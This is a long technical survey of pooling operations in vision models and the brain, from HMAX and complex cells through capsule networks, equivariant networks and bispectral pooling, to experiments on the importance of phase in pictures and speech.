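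Saturation solves the problem only for strong inputs. In Fukushima's formula, adding a second equal input raises the output by 20% if both inputs are 1, but by 71% if both are 0.1. The maximum also has a weakness, because a response of 9 to an unrelated object replaces the bar's response of 8. The maximum is also less useful near the top of the hierarchy, where inputs may be so specific that clutter rarely excites them. There, a weighted sum can interpolate between stored views of an object.

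The comparison with the brain uses recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, of monkeys that had learned to recognize objects like bent paperclips. Some neurons there responded to one view of one object. The table gives the average range over which a neuron, or a top unit of the model, responded more strongly to its own object than to other objects. In the larger version of the model, S2 combines four neighbouring C1 units in all 256 possible ways, and each top unit takes input from the 40 C2 units that its object excites most.

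| Change | Recorded neurons | Model with 10 features | Model with 256 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in depth | 42° | 30.9° | 36.2° |
| Size | about 2 octaves | 2.1 octaves | 1.9 octaves |
| Position | about 4° | 4.6° | 4.4° |

The agreement is good, although the rotation figure for the neurons is probably too high, because the monkeys had seen each object rock 15 degrees either way. The agreement is also weaker evidence for the maximum than it looks, because the modellers chose the pooling ranges by hand, and Serre and Riesenhuber (2004) acknowledge that physiology inspired the original settings only qualitatively.

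Clutter also affected recognition, even with the maximum. When a second paperclip appeared beside the first, the model with ten features recognized the first in only 40% of cases. It succeeded in 90% with 256 features and selective connections, which left out the features that each top unit's own object did not excite.

The larger set of features gives another way to deal with the T and L problem. C2 discards the relative positions of its features, but because the features overlap, they still fix most of the arrangement. In the simulations, the response fell steeply as the image was cut into more tiles and shuffled. Letter pairs work the same way in words. "Cat" and "act" contain the same letters, but "cat" contains the pairs ca and at, while "act" contains ac and ct. Overlap does not always fix the whole arrangement, since the strings xaxbx and xbxax contain the same four pairs.

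Serre (2006) extended the model with a large set of features learned from unlabeled natural images, and reported that its units matched several properties of neurons in V1, the intermediate area V4 and the inferotemporal cortex. By 2007 the model's object recognition results were prominent enough to motivate physiologists to look for the maximum operation in single cells.

### Max-like responses in complex cells

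A complex cell that takes a maximum should respond to two bars as it does to the more effective bar alone. Lampl and colleagues (2004) tested this by recording membrane voltage in anaesthetized cats. In many cells, the response to the pair was close to the larger of the two single-bar responses, while in most cells the sum of those responses did not predict it. On average, the maximum described the responses best whatever the distance between the bars, but the cells differed considerably.

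In an energy unit, by contrast, the two bars interfere, as they did in Emerson and colleagues' recordings. If the bars are equally strong and their phases differ by Δ, the square root of the energy is √(2 + 2 cos Δ) times its value for one bar. This factor is 2 at Δ = 0 and 0 at Δ = 180°. Changing one bar from light to dark reverses the pattern.

Finn (2007), in *Mechanisms Underlying Response Suppression in Cat Visual Cortex*, looked for both patterns in 45 complex cells, using every combination of position and contrast sign. He measured each interaction with the index

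(response to the pair − larger single response) / smaller single response

which is 0 for a maximum and 1 for a sum. If the single responses are 10 and 6 millivolts, a response of 10 to the pair gives 0, 16 gives 1 and 7 gives −0.5.

In some cells the index stayed near 0 at every separation and for every combination of light and dark. In others it rose and fell with separation and reversed when one bar switched between light and dark, as the energy model predicts. The difference between the lowest and highest average index was 0.1 and 0.2 in two max-like cells, and 1.1 and 2.4 in two energy-like cells. Most cells lay in between, with no sign of two separate groups. Lampl and colleagues had therefore averaged over cells that behave quite differently.

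Finn also found that cells with max-like responses tended to respond to a wider range of stripe widths (across 29 cells, this range had a correlation of −0.65 with the variation in the index). This suggested that a max-like cell might be an energy unit with several frequencies. He simulated one unit with a single quadrature pair and another with a second pair tuned to 0.4 times the frequency of the first. The second unit's index varied much less.

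A simplified calculation, which ignores the window and assumes that each pair responds equally to a single bar, shows the effect. Two light bars placed half a cycle apart for the first pair differ in phase by 180 degrees there and by 72 degrees in the second pair. The bars cancel in the first pair, so that pair alone gives an index of −1. With both pairs, the energy is 0 + (2 + 2 cos 72°) ≈ 2.62, compared with 2 for a single bar. After the square root, the index is 0.14, close to that of a maximum.

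A max-like response therefore doesn't prove that a cell selects its largest input. Squaring and adding can produce a similar response, though not automatically. With many frequencies, the cosine terms tend to cancel, and two equal bars give 1.41 times the response to one, an index of 0.41. For the index to get closer to zero, the output has to saturate more strongly than a square root. Finn also leaves open the possibility that inhibition produces the effect.

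*Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex* (2025) compared responses to discs, rings and both together in cats. In the upper layers, complex cells' responses to the combination were much smaller than the sum of their separate responses, while in the lower layers they were close to the sum. Finn's preliminary check had found no relation between cortical depth and max-like behaviour. The two results need not conflict, because the rings extended well beyond the area that drives a cell most strongly, and the experiment did not directly test for a maximum.

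### Sensitivity to one-pixel shifts

Pooling layers usually keep their outputs at only some positions, which saves computation but damages the invariance. The spacing between the positions they keep is the *stride*. Take the row of responses

0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0

and pool it by taking the maximum of each successive pair, which is a stride of two. The result is 5, 5, 5, 5. Shift the row one place to the right, with wrap-around, and the result is 0, 5, 0, 5. If the next layer averages these outputs, its value drops from 5 to 2.5 after a shift of one pixel.

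This change comes from keeping only every second value, not from the maximum alone. Taking the maximum over two neighbours at every position of the original row gives 5, 5, 5, 0, 5, 5, 5, 0, and a shift merely moves this sequence along. The sequence contains a ripple that alternates between +1.25 and −1.25. At every second position the ripple has the same sign, so it looks like a constant, and a one-pixel shift reverses the sign of that constant. This is *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling appears as a coarser one. Aliasing also explains why the wavelet coefficients that Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues studied changed so much under small shifts.

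The remedy is to blur before discarding positions. Replacing each value by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour removes the alternating ripple completely. The remaining values are then 3.75, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 before the shift and 2.5, 5, 2.5, 5 after it. Individual outputs still change, but by 1.25 instead of 5, and their average stays at 3.75. The blur also removes fine detail, turning 5, 0, 5, 0 into 2.5 everywhere.

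Summing squares works better than taking the maximum here. Over the same pairs, the energies are 25, 25, 25 and 25 before the shift and 0, 50, 0 and 50 after it. Their average stays at 25 because each response enters exactly one sum, wherever the boundaries between pairs fall. Taking the square root before averaging removes this advantage, because the average then falls from 5 to 3.54.

Azulay and Weiss concluded that this kind of subsampling makes modern convolutional networks sensitive to one-pixel shifts. In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and then subsampling. In his experiments, this made the networks' classifications more stable under shifts and slightly more accurate.

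The larger version of HMAX also spaces its C1 units half a receptive field's width apart. Its published tests moved the objects in steps of 16 pixels, so they could not have revealed a sensitivity to shifts of a single pixel.

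## Invariance, equivariance and the objection that pooling discards pose

Pooling in small steps preserves the arrangement of parts only roughly. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang objected in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) that this is too rough for some tasks. Each round of pooling and subsampling makes a feature's *pose* (its position, orientation and size) less certain. By the layer that detects noses and mouths, the outputs no longer specify their exact positions, which are needed to tell one person's face from another's.

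Their alternative is the *capsule*, a small group of neurons that outputs the probability that some visual entity is present and a list of numbers for the entity's pose. The probability should be invariant over a limited range of views, while the pose numbers should be equivariant.

### Checking a whole against its parts

Suppose that in a standard upright face, the nose is 3 units below the midpoint between the eyes, and the mouth is 6 units below that midpoint. A nose at (10, 7) then implies a midpoint at (10, 10), and a mouth at (10, 4) implies the same point, so the two parts fit one face. A mouth at (13, 4) implies a midpoint at (13, 10), so the two parts no longer form a face, although both are still present. Units that pool over an area containing both mouth positions could give the same output in both cases.

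If the face is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, the offsets turn with it and point left instead of up. A nose at (10, 7) and a mouth at (13, 7) now both predict (7, 7). The same stored offsets work for every orientation, provided each part's pose includes its angle. Hinton and colleagues write each pose as a matrix and multiply it by a fixed matrix that represents the relation between part and whole.

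The lowest capsules learn from an image, a shifted copy and the size of the shift. Each capsule computes a probability p and a position (x, y). The network adds the known shift to x and y, uses the result to draw the capsule's contribution to the shifted image, and multiplies that contribution by p. The output matches the shifted copy only if x and y follow the entity's position. With 30 capsules trained on handwritten digits, a 3-pixel shift changed the x outputs by the right amount, except near the limits of a capsule's range. Larger versions handled rotation, scaling and changes of 3D viewpoint.

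These demonstrations showed that a network can learn pose coordinates, but Hinton and colleagues reported no recognition accuracy. They also conceded a serious weakness, which is that a capsule has only one set of pose numbers, so if two noses fall within its region, it cannot represent both.

### Length for presence, direction for pose

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, put both outputs into one vector. Its length gives the probability that the entity is present, and its direction gives the pose. An energy unit divides the same information in the same way, but it passes on only the length, whereas a capsule passes on the whole vector. To keep the length below 1, the network converts a capsule's total input s into

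v = |s|²/(1 + |s|²) · s/|s|

which leaves the direction alone. Inputs of length 0.1, 1 and 3 become outputs of length 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9.

The total input s is a weighted sum of predictions from the capsules one layer down. Each lower capsule predicts a higher capsule's vector by multiplying its own vector by a learned matrix. Two predictions of length 1, both at full weight, give an output of length 0.8 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions, so the length depends on whether the parts' predictions of the pose agree. The network then adjusts the weights, sending more of each lower capsule's output to the higher capsules whose vectors match its predictions. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds of this *routing*.

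| Test | Error, convolutional network | Error, capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| Pairs of heavily overlapping digits | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Digits with distortions absent from training | 34% | 21% |

The last row is the most relevant to the objection. Both networks were trained only on shifted digits, and both classified about 99.2% of new shifted digits correctly. The convolutional network used max pooling. On ordinary digits, the capsule network's gain is 14 images in 10,000. Most of that gain depends on an extra training term that makes the network reconstruct the digit from its capsule vector. Without that term, the error was 0.34% with one round of routing and 0.35% with three.

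On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds. Capsules work best when they can account for everything in an image, and photographs contain too much clutter for a network of reasonable size to model.

Routing was also too slow for large collections such as ImageNet, according to *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018). Later designs changed other parts of the scheme. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) moved presence to a separate unit and put the pose in a 4 by 4 matrix, so the length no longer had to stand for presence. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues replaced the routing with standard encoder networks and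 classified images without labels. Their method reached 98.7% on MNIST but only 55% on house numbers from street photographs. Both were records for unsupervised classification at the time, but the drop shows that capsules still had difficulty with less tidy images.

### Pooling only at the end

Group-equivariant networks also preserve pose, but its behaviour is built in rather than learned. A *group* is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the four quarter turns. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016), by Cohen and Welling, extended convolution from shifts to such groups.

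For quarter turns, the first layer applies each filter in four orientations at every position. Suppose an edge lies 3 pixels to the right of the image's centre and 1 pixel above it, and the filters at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees respond there with

(8, 2, 0, 1)

Now turn the image 90 degrees anticlockwise. The edge moves to 1 pixel left of the centre and 3 above it, and the responses there are

(1, 8, 2, 0)

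The numbers are the same but shifted by one place, so the filter at 90 degrees now gives the value that the filter at 0 degrees gave before.

A filter in the second layer has weights for both position and orientation, so it might detect a corner made of a 0-degree edge with a 90-degree edge 2 pixels above it. The filter's quarter-turn copy detects a 90-degree edge with a 180-degree edge 2 pixels to the left, which is the same corner after the turn. The second layer's responses therefore move in the same way as the first layer's, and so do those of every later layer. The network takes the maximum or the norm over the four orientations only at the last step. If it had pooled over orientation after the first layer, the second layer could not have distinguished a corner from two parallel edges.

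Steerable convolutional networks do the same for rotations by any angle. They store features as coordinates in the planes of the steerable filters, where turning the image by θ turns the coordinates by kθ. The steps between layers must preserve this relation. Setting negative coordinates to zero breaks it, because (1, −1) becomes (1, 0) while (1, 1), the same vector turned by 90 degrees, stays unchanged, and the results are no longer turned copies of each other. Rescaling a vector according to its length, as capsules do, preserves it. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reports a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure, with convolution defined over that group.

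### What norms discard beyond the shift

An equivariant network must pool somewhere to give an invariant answer. The usual ways of pooling discard more than the pose. For example, the lists (8, 2, 0, 1) and (8, 0, 2, 1) have the same maximum and norm, but no quarter turn changes one into the other.

With continuous shifts, the loss shows up in the phases. Take two patterns on a ring, where t is the angle around it:

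f(t) = cos t + cos 2t

g(t) = cos t − cos 2t

Both f and g contain harmonic 1 (one cycle around the ring) and harmonic 2 (two cycles), each with amplitude 1, so their projection norms agree for both harmonics. But f ranges from −1.125 to 2, with a tall bright peak, while g ranges from −2 to 1.125, with a deep dark trough, so no shift can turn one into the other.

Write the harmonics as A₁ cos(t − φ₁) and A₂ cos(2t − φ₂). A shift by δ adds δ to φ₁ and 2δ to φ₂ so, like φ₃ − 3φ₁ for the steerable filters, the quantity

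2φ₁ − φ₂

stays the same. This *relative phase* is 0 for f and −180 degrees for g. Shift invariance does not require discarding it, but taking a separate norm for each harmonic does so anyway. A pattern with 10 harmonics has 20 coordinates. Removing its position costs one of them, while the 10 norms discard 10. The excess comes from treating the planes separately.

The *bispectrum* retains the relative phases by multiplying harmonics in threes. Write harmonic k as a complex number zₖ with length Aₖ and angle φₖ, and let z* be z with its angle reversed. Then

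B(j, k) = zⱼ zₖ z*ⱼ₊ₖ

A shift by δ adds jδ and kδ to the angle of this product and subtracts (j + k)δ, so the product doesn't change. B(1, 1) has length A₁²A₂ and angle 2φ₁ − φ₂, so it equals 1 for f and −1 for g.

An invariant is *complete* if two inputs give the same value only when a transformation in the group turns one into the other. The bispectrum is complete for almost all signals, and the exceptions have harmonics of zero strength. For example, it loses the relative phase 3φ₂ − 2φ₃ of a pattern made only of harmonics 2 and 3, because every product that could link the two also contains an absent harmonic, such as 1, 4 or 5, and is therefore zero. The bispectrum also takes a lot of computation, because the number of products grows with the square of the number of frequencies. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) presents a complete layer that computes only some of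 the products. For 128 cyclic shifts, it computes 128 products instead of 8,256.

### Networks with a bispectrum

*Bispectral Neural Networks* (Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns its filters instead of using fixed waves. The network applies a learned linear layer and then multiplies the responses in threes. One training term pulls together the outputs for transformed copies of the same image, and a second keeps the linear layer from losing information. As with Kohonen's episodes, the training data has to identify which images belong together but doesn't have to specify how they are related.

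The training data were 100 patches of natural images and their transformed copies. The filters became the waves of the Fourier transform when the copies were shifted, and resembled wave patterns suited to a disc when the copies were rotated. A classifier on top of the rotation network identified 98.1% of rotated digits, compared with 99.3% for E2CNN, a steerable network with rotation built in.

Sanborn and colleagues tested for completeness by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network's output matched its output for a chosen digit. With the bispectral network, the noise always turned into a rotated copy of that digit. With E2CNN, they found many noisy or unrelated images that gave the same output as the digit. The comparison is somewhat uneven because they used the bispectral network's output before its classifier, but used E2CNN's output just before its final decision,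 where discarding handwriting style as well as rotation can help classification.

A fairer test keeps the rest of the network fixed and changes only the final pooling. Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues (2026) did this in *bispectrum* on three-dimensional scans of organs, using the 24 rotations of a cube. The bispectrum classified 78.5% correctly and max pooling 73.6%. Norm pooling did worse than the bispectrum at every training-set size from 100 up. The bispectrum's lead over max pooling disappeared with 250 or fewer training scans and was not significant in the widest network. On flat images of tissue, with eight rotations, the methods performed equally well. Mathe and colleagues suggest that pooling over a larger group discards more, which would explain why the results differed between the two data sets, but two data sets are too few to establish this.

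Keeping only the norms reduced accuracy much more on digits projected onto a sphere. A classifier that received only the total energy at each frequency reached 77.7% on rotated digits, while one that received a reduced bispectrum reached 95.8%. Making the first classifier 48 times larger raised its accuracy only to 80.1%, so the missing phases limited its accuracy, not its size. An equivariant network that learned its own features reached 96.1%, about the same as the bispectrum classifier.

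### Position in a population of pooled units

One reply to Hinton's objection is that a later layer receives many pooled outputs, and together they can specify a position that each leaves vague. Take two energy units with bell-shaped windows of width σ, centred at −σ and +σ. For a thin bar of strength A at position p, measured in units of σ, the norms are

A exp(−(p + 1)²/2) and A exp(−(p − 1)²/2)

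The bar's strength cancels when the second norm is divided by the first, and the logarithm of this ratio is 2p. With the bar at 0.3, the norms are 0.43A and 0.78A, their ratio is 1.82, and half its logarithm is 0.3.

This method works for only one bar at a time. Two equal bars at the same distance on either side of the middle give a ratio of 1, the same as one bar in the middle. Capsules also have difficulty with two instances. The method can also need many units. With ten steps each for horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and size, it would need 10,000 units to have one for every combination, while a capsule needs four numbers. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that overlapping units can represent pose but rejected the method as inefficient.

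The visual cortex appears to retain pose in some such distributed form. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (2016), Hong and colleagues compared several visual areas and found that the population of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex represents an object's position, size and pose more explicitly than earlier areas do. Yet HMAX models the neurons in this area as tolerant of changes in these properties. A hierarchical neural network model showed the same trend as the cortex. So a hierarchy that becomes better at recognizing objects need not lose their poses. But the finding concerns whole objects, and Hinton's argument also requires the precise relation between parts.

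Equivariance requires more than keeping information about a transformation, because the representation must also change by a fixed rule. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) measured how predictably trained image and speech networks respond to changes such as hue, brightness and pitch. Larger networks often responded less predictably, perhaps because their representations are more complicated.

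### Building the symmetry in or learning it

A network with enough data might learn a symmetry that its designers did not build in. Some prominent systems rely on this, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It uses an ordinary architecture and trains on randomly transformed copies of its data, a method called *augmentation*. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) offers some support from image classification. Its equivariant networks clearly beat an ordinary one when trained on 10% of the data, but performed practically the same as it when trained on all the data.

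In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers on simulated collisions of rigid objects. One was ordinary, and the other was built to be equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. With little data the equivariant model was much better, but augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary model trained for thousands of passes over the data.

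Augmentation did not close the gap between the models at equal compute. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model had about half the error of the ordinary one at every amount of compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The fitted curves give a ratio of ordinary to equivariant error of 2.3 at the smallest amount and 1.8 at the largest, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a constant ratio. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealized operations, and real training times for equal counts could differ by a factor of ten, so an ordinary model that uses the hardware better might still be faster to train.

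The evidence for built-in symmetry is stronger in studies of the forces between atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the error of equivariant networks falls faster as data, model size and computation grow, so their advantage increases with scale. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes an ordinary network trained to make its internal representation transform predictably. Increasing the training data from 1 to 4 million molecules reduced the departure from equivariance by 48% and improved predictions by 40 to 60%. With augmentation alone, larger models did worse than smaller ones. An ordinary architecture can therefore learn the symmetry, but in this case it needed a training signal designed for that purpose.

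Most of these comparisons are between networks with a symmetry and networks without it. The pooling objection is about the narrower choice between reducing features to invariant numbers early and keeping their coordinates. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, describes a test of this choice with NequIP, a network that predicts the forces between atoms. One version passed only rotation-invariant numbers between its layers, and others also passed features that turn with the molecule. With the number of weights and features matched, error fell faster with more training data in the versions that also passed turning features. All the versions have exact rotational symmetry, so the faster improvement came from keeping the coordinates.

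## How much of a signal its phase carries

To find out what the discarded coordinates contribute, one can rebuild a signal from its lengths alone, or from its angles alone, and look at or listen to the result. This is more direct than comparing trained networks. *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981) collects experiments of this kind on pictures, speech and crystals.

They used the Fourier transform, which represents a whole signal as a sum of waves. Each wave's amplitude is proportional to the length of the signal's projection onto the plane for that frequency, and its phase is the projection's angle in that plane. Discarding every phase is therefore like applying an unwindowed energy unit at every frequency.

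### Swapping amplitudes and phases

Oppenheim and Lim combined the phases of one photograph, A, with the amplitudes of another, B. When they inverted the transform, the result looked like A, and the opposite combination looked like B. The same was true of two spoken sentences when the transform covered each whole sentence. Crystallographers had found something similar in the 1960s, when a map built from the phases of one crystal structure and the amplitudes of another showed the atoms roughly where they were in the first structure.

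Phase also matters more than amplitude when one of the two is removed entirely. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) describe a picture with its true amplitudes and all phases set to zero as a small bright region near the origin on a dark background. With the true phases and all amplitudes set to 1, the picture is still recognizable, though it looks noisy and its edges are exaggerated.

Liu, He and Smit (1992), in *The importance of phase in the perception of intervocalic stop consonants*, measured the effect for consonants such as b and t between two vowels. Listeners identified about 66% of the consonants from the phases alone and less than 25% from the amplitudes alone. When the phases and amplitudes came from different utterances, listeners heard the consonant from the utterance that supplied the phases in over 55% of cases and the consonant from the other utterance in under 22%.

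### Why edges need aligned phases

Part of the explanation is that natural images have similar amplitudes. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, note that amplitude falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Photograph A therefore loses little when given B's amplitudes. But this can't be the whole explanation, since pictures also remain recognizable when all their amplitudes are set to 1, which is nothing like 1/f.

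The other part is that phases determine where things are, since a shift changes only the phases. An edge also needs many waves to line up at one point. A square wave, which is a repeating edge, is the sum

sin t + ⅓ sin 3t + ⅕ sin 5t + …

Its first three harmonics all cross zero going upwards at t = 0. They are equally steep there because, for example, the third harmonic has a third of the amplitude but three times as many cycles. Their sum is therefore three times as steep as the first harmonic alone. The table gives this sum, first with these phases and then with a different phase for the third harmonic. The amplitudes are 1, ⅓ and ⅕ in every column.

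| Position t | Phases of the square wave | Third harmonic moved by 180° | Third harmonic moved by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | −0.93 | −0.27 | −0.60 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 30° | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 90° | 0.87 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| 120° | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 150° | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The first pattern jumps at 0 degrees and then stays roughly level. In the second, the peaks of all three harmonics coincide at 90 degrees, so the edge becomes a bright line. In the third, the harmonics never line up completely, so they form a lopsided bump.

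The phases can also be swapped between the edge and a sharp line at 0 degrees, cos t + cos 3t + cos 5t. The phases of the edge with the amplitudes of the line give sin t + sin 3t + sin 5t, which still jumps at 0 degrees, from −2 at −30 degrees to 2 at 30 degrees. The phases of the line with the amplitudes of the edge give cos t + ⅓ cos 3t + ⅕ cos 5t, which still peaks at 0 degrees. Changing the amplitudes affects how sharp the feature looks, but not whether it is an edge or a line.

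Oppenheim and Lim give two examples of signals in which phase does not dominate. In the first, they joined a sentence to its own reversal, with a strong click between them, so that every phase was zero. The phase-only version of this signal is a single click, so only the amplitudes distinguish the original from other signals built this way. The second example is a long, steady vowel, which loses its character in a phase-only version because its resonances appear as peaks in the amplitudes. Oppenheim and Lim propose that a phase-only signal stays intelligible if the amplitudes of the long transform vary smoothly enough with frequency.

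### Smaller windows in pictures

When a program transforms a whole picture, each wave spans all of it, so only the phases show where things are. If the program cuts the picture into patches and transforms each one separately, the amplitudes also give some information about location. For example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels gives 1,024 patches of 8 by 8, and the amplitudes show which patches contain strong vertical detail, which locates an edge to within 8 pixels. With one-pixel patches, each amplitude is the brightness of a pixel, so discarding the phases loses no information.

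Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991), in *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, swapped phases and amplitudes between pictures patch by patch. The result looked like the picture that supplied the phases when the patches were large relative to the image, but like the one that supplied the amplitudes when the patches were small enough. Average brightness, which counts as an amplitude at zero frequency, did not fully account for this reversal. Blurring the pictures beforehand made amplitude more dominant, so whether phase or amplitude dominates depends on the picture's content as well as the patch size.

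Morgan and colleagues conclude that, in a picture divided into patches, the positions of the patches give the layout and the amplitudes supply most of the visible texture inside each patch. In a transform of the whole image, the phases also have to encode the layout.

### Smaller windows in speech

The same contrast holds for speech. Milios and Oppenheim (1983) describe the phases of short stretches as relatively unimportant to listeners, but those of a long transform as carrying most of the intelligibility. Broussard, Hickok and Saberi (2017), in *Robustness of speech intelligibility at moderate levels of spectral degradation*, cite earlier studies that put the crossover between the two cases at about 128 milliseconds. This is longer than an average phoneme, about 30 milliseconds, and shorter than an average syllable, about 250.

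The crossover also depends on the shape of the window. Paliwal and Alsteris (2003), in *Usefulness of Phase Spectrum in Human Speech Perception*, asked 12 listeners to identify 16 consonants from recordings that kept only the amplitudes or only the phases of each window. They tested a tapered window, which fades at both ends, and a rectangular one, which cuts off abruptly. The table gives the percentage of consonants listeners identified correctly.

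| Window | Amplitudes only | Phases only | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ms, tapered | 84.2 | 59.8 | 88.8 |
| 32 ms, rectangular | 78.1 | 79.9 | 88.8 |
| 1,024 ms, tapered | 14.1 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| 1,024 ms, rectangular | 13.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |

With the amplitudes alone, intelligibility stayed nearly constant for windows of 16 to 64 milliseconds and dropped sharply for longer ones. With the phases alone and a rectangular window, it was about the same at every length, so phases can keep speech intelligible even in short windows. However, successive windows overlapped by seven-eighths. Because neighbouring windows share most of their samples, their phases jointly restrict the amplitudes, and a phase-only recording still contains some amplitude information.

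Phase becomes important again in very short windows. Kazama and colleagues (2010) found it significant above 256 milliseconds and also below 4. Peer and Gerkmann (2022), in *Phase-Aware Deep Speech Enhancement*, saw the same trend in a neural network that removes noise from speech by estimating the clean amplitudes and phases separately. With 32-millisecond windows, the estimated amplitudes gave nearly all the improvement and the estimated phases alone gave almost none. In shorter windows, the phases contributed more and the amplitudes less, and measured quality was best at 4 milliseconds. Ten listeners broadly confirmed the shift, although they rated the complete output about equally at 4 and 32 milliseconds.

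Speech differs from pictures here because a sound wave takes negative values. In a window of one sample, the amplitude is the sample's absolute value and the phase is its sign, so discarding the phase loses information even in the shortest window.

Most of these studies completely destroyed either the phases or the amplitudes. Broussard and colleagues corrupted both to various degrees, with five listeners for each window length. With 30-millisecond windows, corrupting the phases did little harm when the amplitudes were intact, but considerable harm when the amplitudes were already half corrupted. Local phase may therefore seem unnecessary only because the amplitudes are good enough by themselves.

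### Adding noise to the phases

Wichmann and colleagues measured how much phase error people tolerate in whole pictures. They added a random error, drawn uniformly between −α and +α, to the phase of every wave and left the amplitudes unchanged. Observers saw two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and chose the one that contained an animal. Guessing would give 50% correct.

Averaged over 13 observers, performance stayed close to 100% with phase errors of up to 90 degrees either way, and was above 75% at 120 degrees. At 180 degrees, where no phase information remains, it was just above chance. That small margin probably comes from the amplitudes, which still show whether one orientation dominates.

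Phase errors lower the contrast of edges because the waves no longer line up fully. To test whether this loss of contrast explains people's mistakes, Wichmann and colleagues also showed observers the original photographs at reduced contrast. They converted phase noise into contrast by taking the cosine of the average phase error. Noise of up to 90 degrees averages 45 degrees, so it corresponds to a contrast of 0.71. Observers did worse with phase noise than with the equivalent contrast reduction. Wichmann and colleagues conclude that phase noise also damages the edges and outlines people use to recognize objects.

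The size of this difference is less certain than its direction. If many noisy copies of an edge are averaged, the remaining contrast is the average of the cosines, not the cosine of the average. This contrast is sin α/α, with α in radians, which gives 0.64 at 90 degrees and 0.41 at 120 degrees. The published rule gives 0.5 at 120 degrees. Because the rule assigns too high a contrast to each noise level, the true difference is probably smaller than reported.

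Amplitudes contain information about what a scene shows. According to Wichmann and colleagues, a program by Torralba and Oliva separated natural from man-made scenes with 80% accuracy using three numbers that summarize the amplitudes. People seem to make little use of this information. In a related experiment, giving every photograph the same average power spectrum did not change how long observers needed to see it. *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization* (2008) cites evidence that randomizing the phases disrupts people's ability to categorize scenes, but also that a phase-randomized scene shown first speeds up the categorization of a later one by 15 to 18 milliseconds, as much as a normal scene does.

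### Phase in models of texture

Texture is a good test for local amplitudes, because the exact position of each pebble or thread hardly matters. Simoncelli and Portilla (1998), in *Texture Characterization via Joint Statistics of Wavelet Coefficient Magnitudes*, filtered a sample with quadrature pairs at several scales and orientations. They measured the correlations between responses at nearby positions, and between local amplitudes across positions, orientations and adjacent scales. A program can adjust random noise until it has the same statistics as the sample. If the result looks like a different texture, the list of statistics is incomplete.

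This list has no entry for the way phases at different scales line up. Consider two striped patterns:

sin t + ½ sin 2t

sin t − ½ sin 2t

From left to right, the first pattern brightens quickly and darkens slowly, and the second does the reverse. They are mirror images, so they have the same amplitudes and contain the same brightness values in the same proportions. They differ only in relative phase, which is 90 degrees for the first and −90 degrees for the second.

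Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, added a statistic for this relation. They doubled the phase of each coarse response, so that it changes at the same rate as the phase of the response one scale finer, and correlated the two responses. Adding this statistic fixed the model's failures on some textures, notably those with shading or shadows. Even local amplitudes can therefore be insufficient, because they leave out how the phases of different units relate.

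### What this means for one small subspace

The swap experiment replaces the angles in thousands of planes at once, so it does not measure what a single unit loses. A short calculation gives that loss for one subspace. Suppose the responses s of n orthonormal filters follow the density of independent subspace analysis, proportional to e^(−α‖s‖), where α now sets the scale. All directions are then equally likely, and the length ‖s‖ has mean n/α and mean square n(n + 1)/α².

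If we know only the direction of the projection, the best reconstruction, measured by squared error, uses the mean length. It recovers a share

(n/α)² / (n(n + 1)/α²) = n/(n + 1)

of the energy, which is 67% in two dimensions and 80% in four. If we know only the length, the best guess is zero, and it recovers nothing. With bell-curve responses in two dimensions, the direction recovers π/4, or 79%. Oppenheim and Lim report a similar figure from Kermisch, who calculated that about 78% of the light in the image from a phase-only hologram belongs to the faithful copy.

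The direction of a projection is more useful than its length for reconstructing a signal, even in a single small subspace, unless other units supply the information that the length leaves out. The length is the more useful of the two when the task is to detect whether a pattern is present.

Discarding the phase also loses less information about position in a local unit than in a transform of the whole picture. If a Gabor pair is tuned to stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, its angle gives the wave's position within one cycle, and the unit's window still gives the approximate location. But without the angle, later stages can't check whether the unit's phase lines up with that of a finer unit at the same place.

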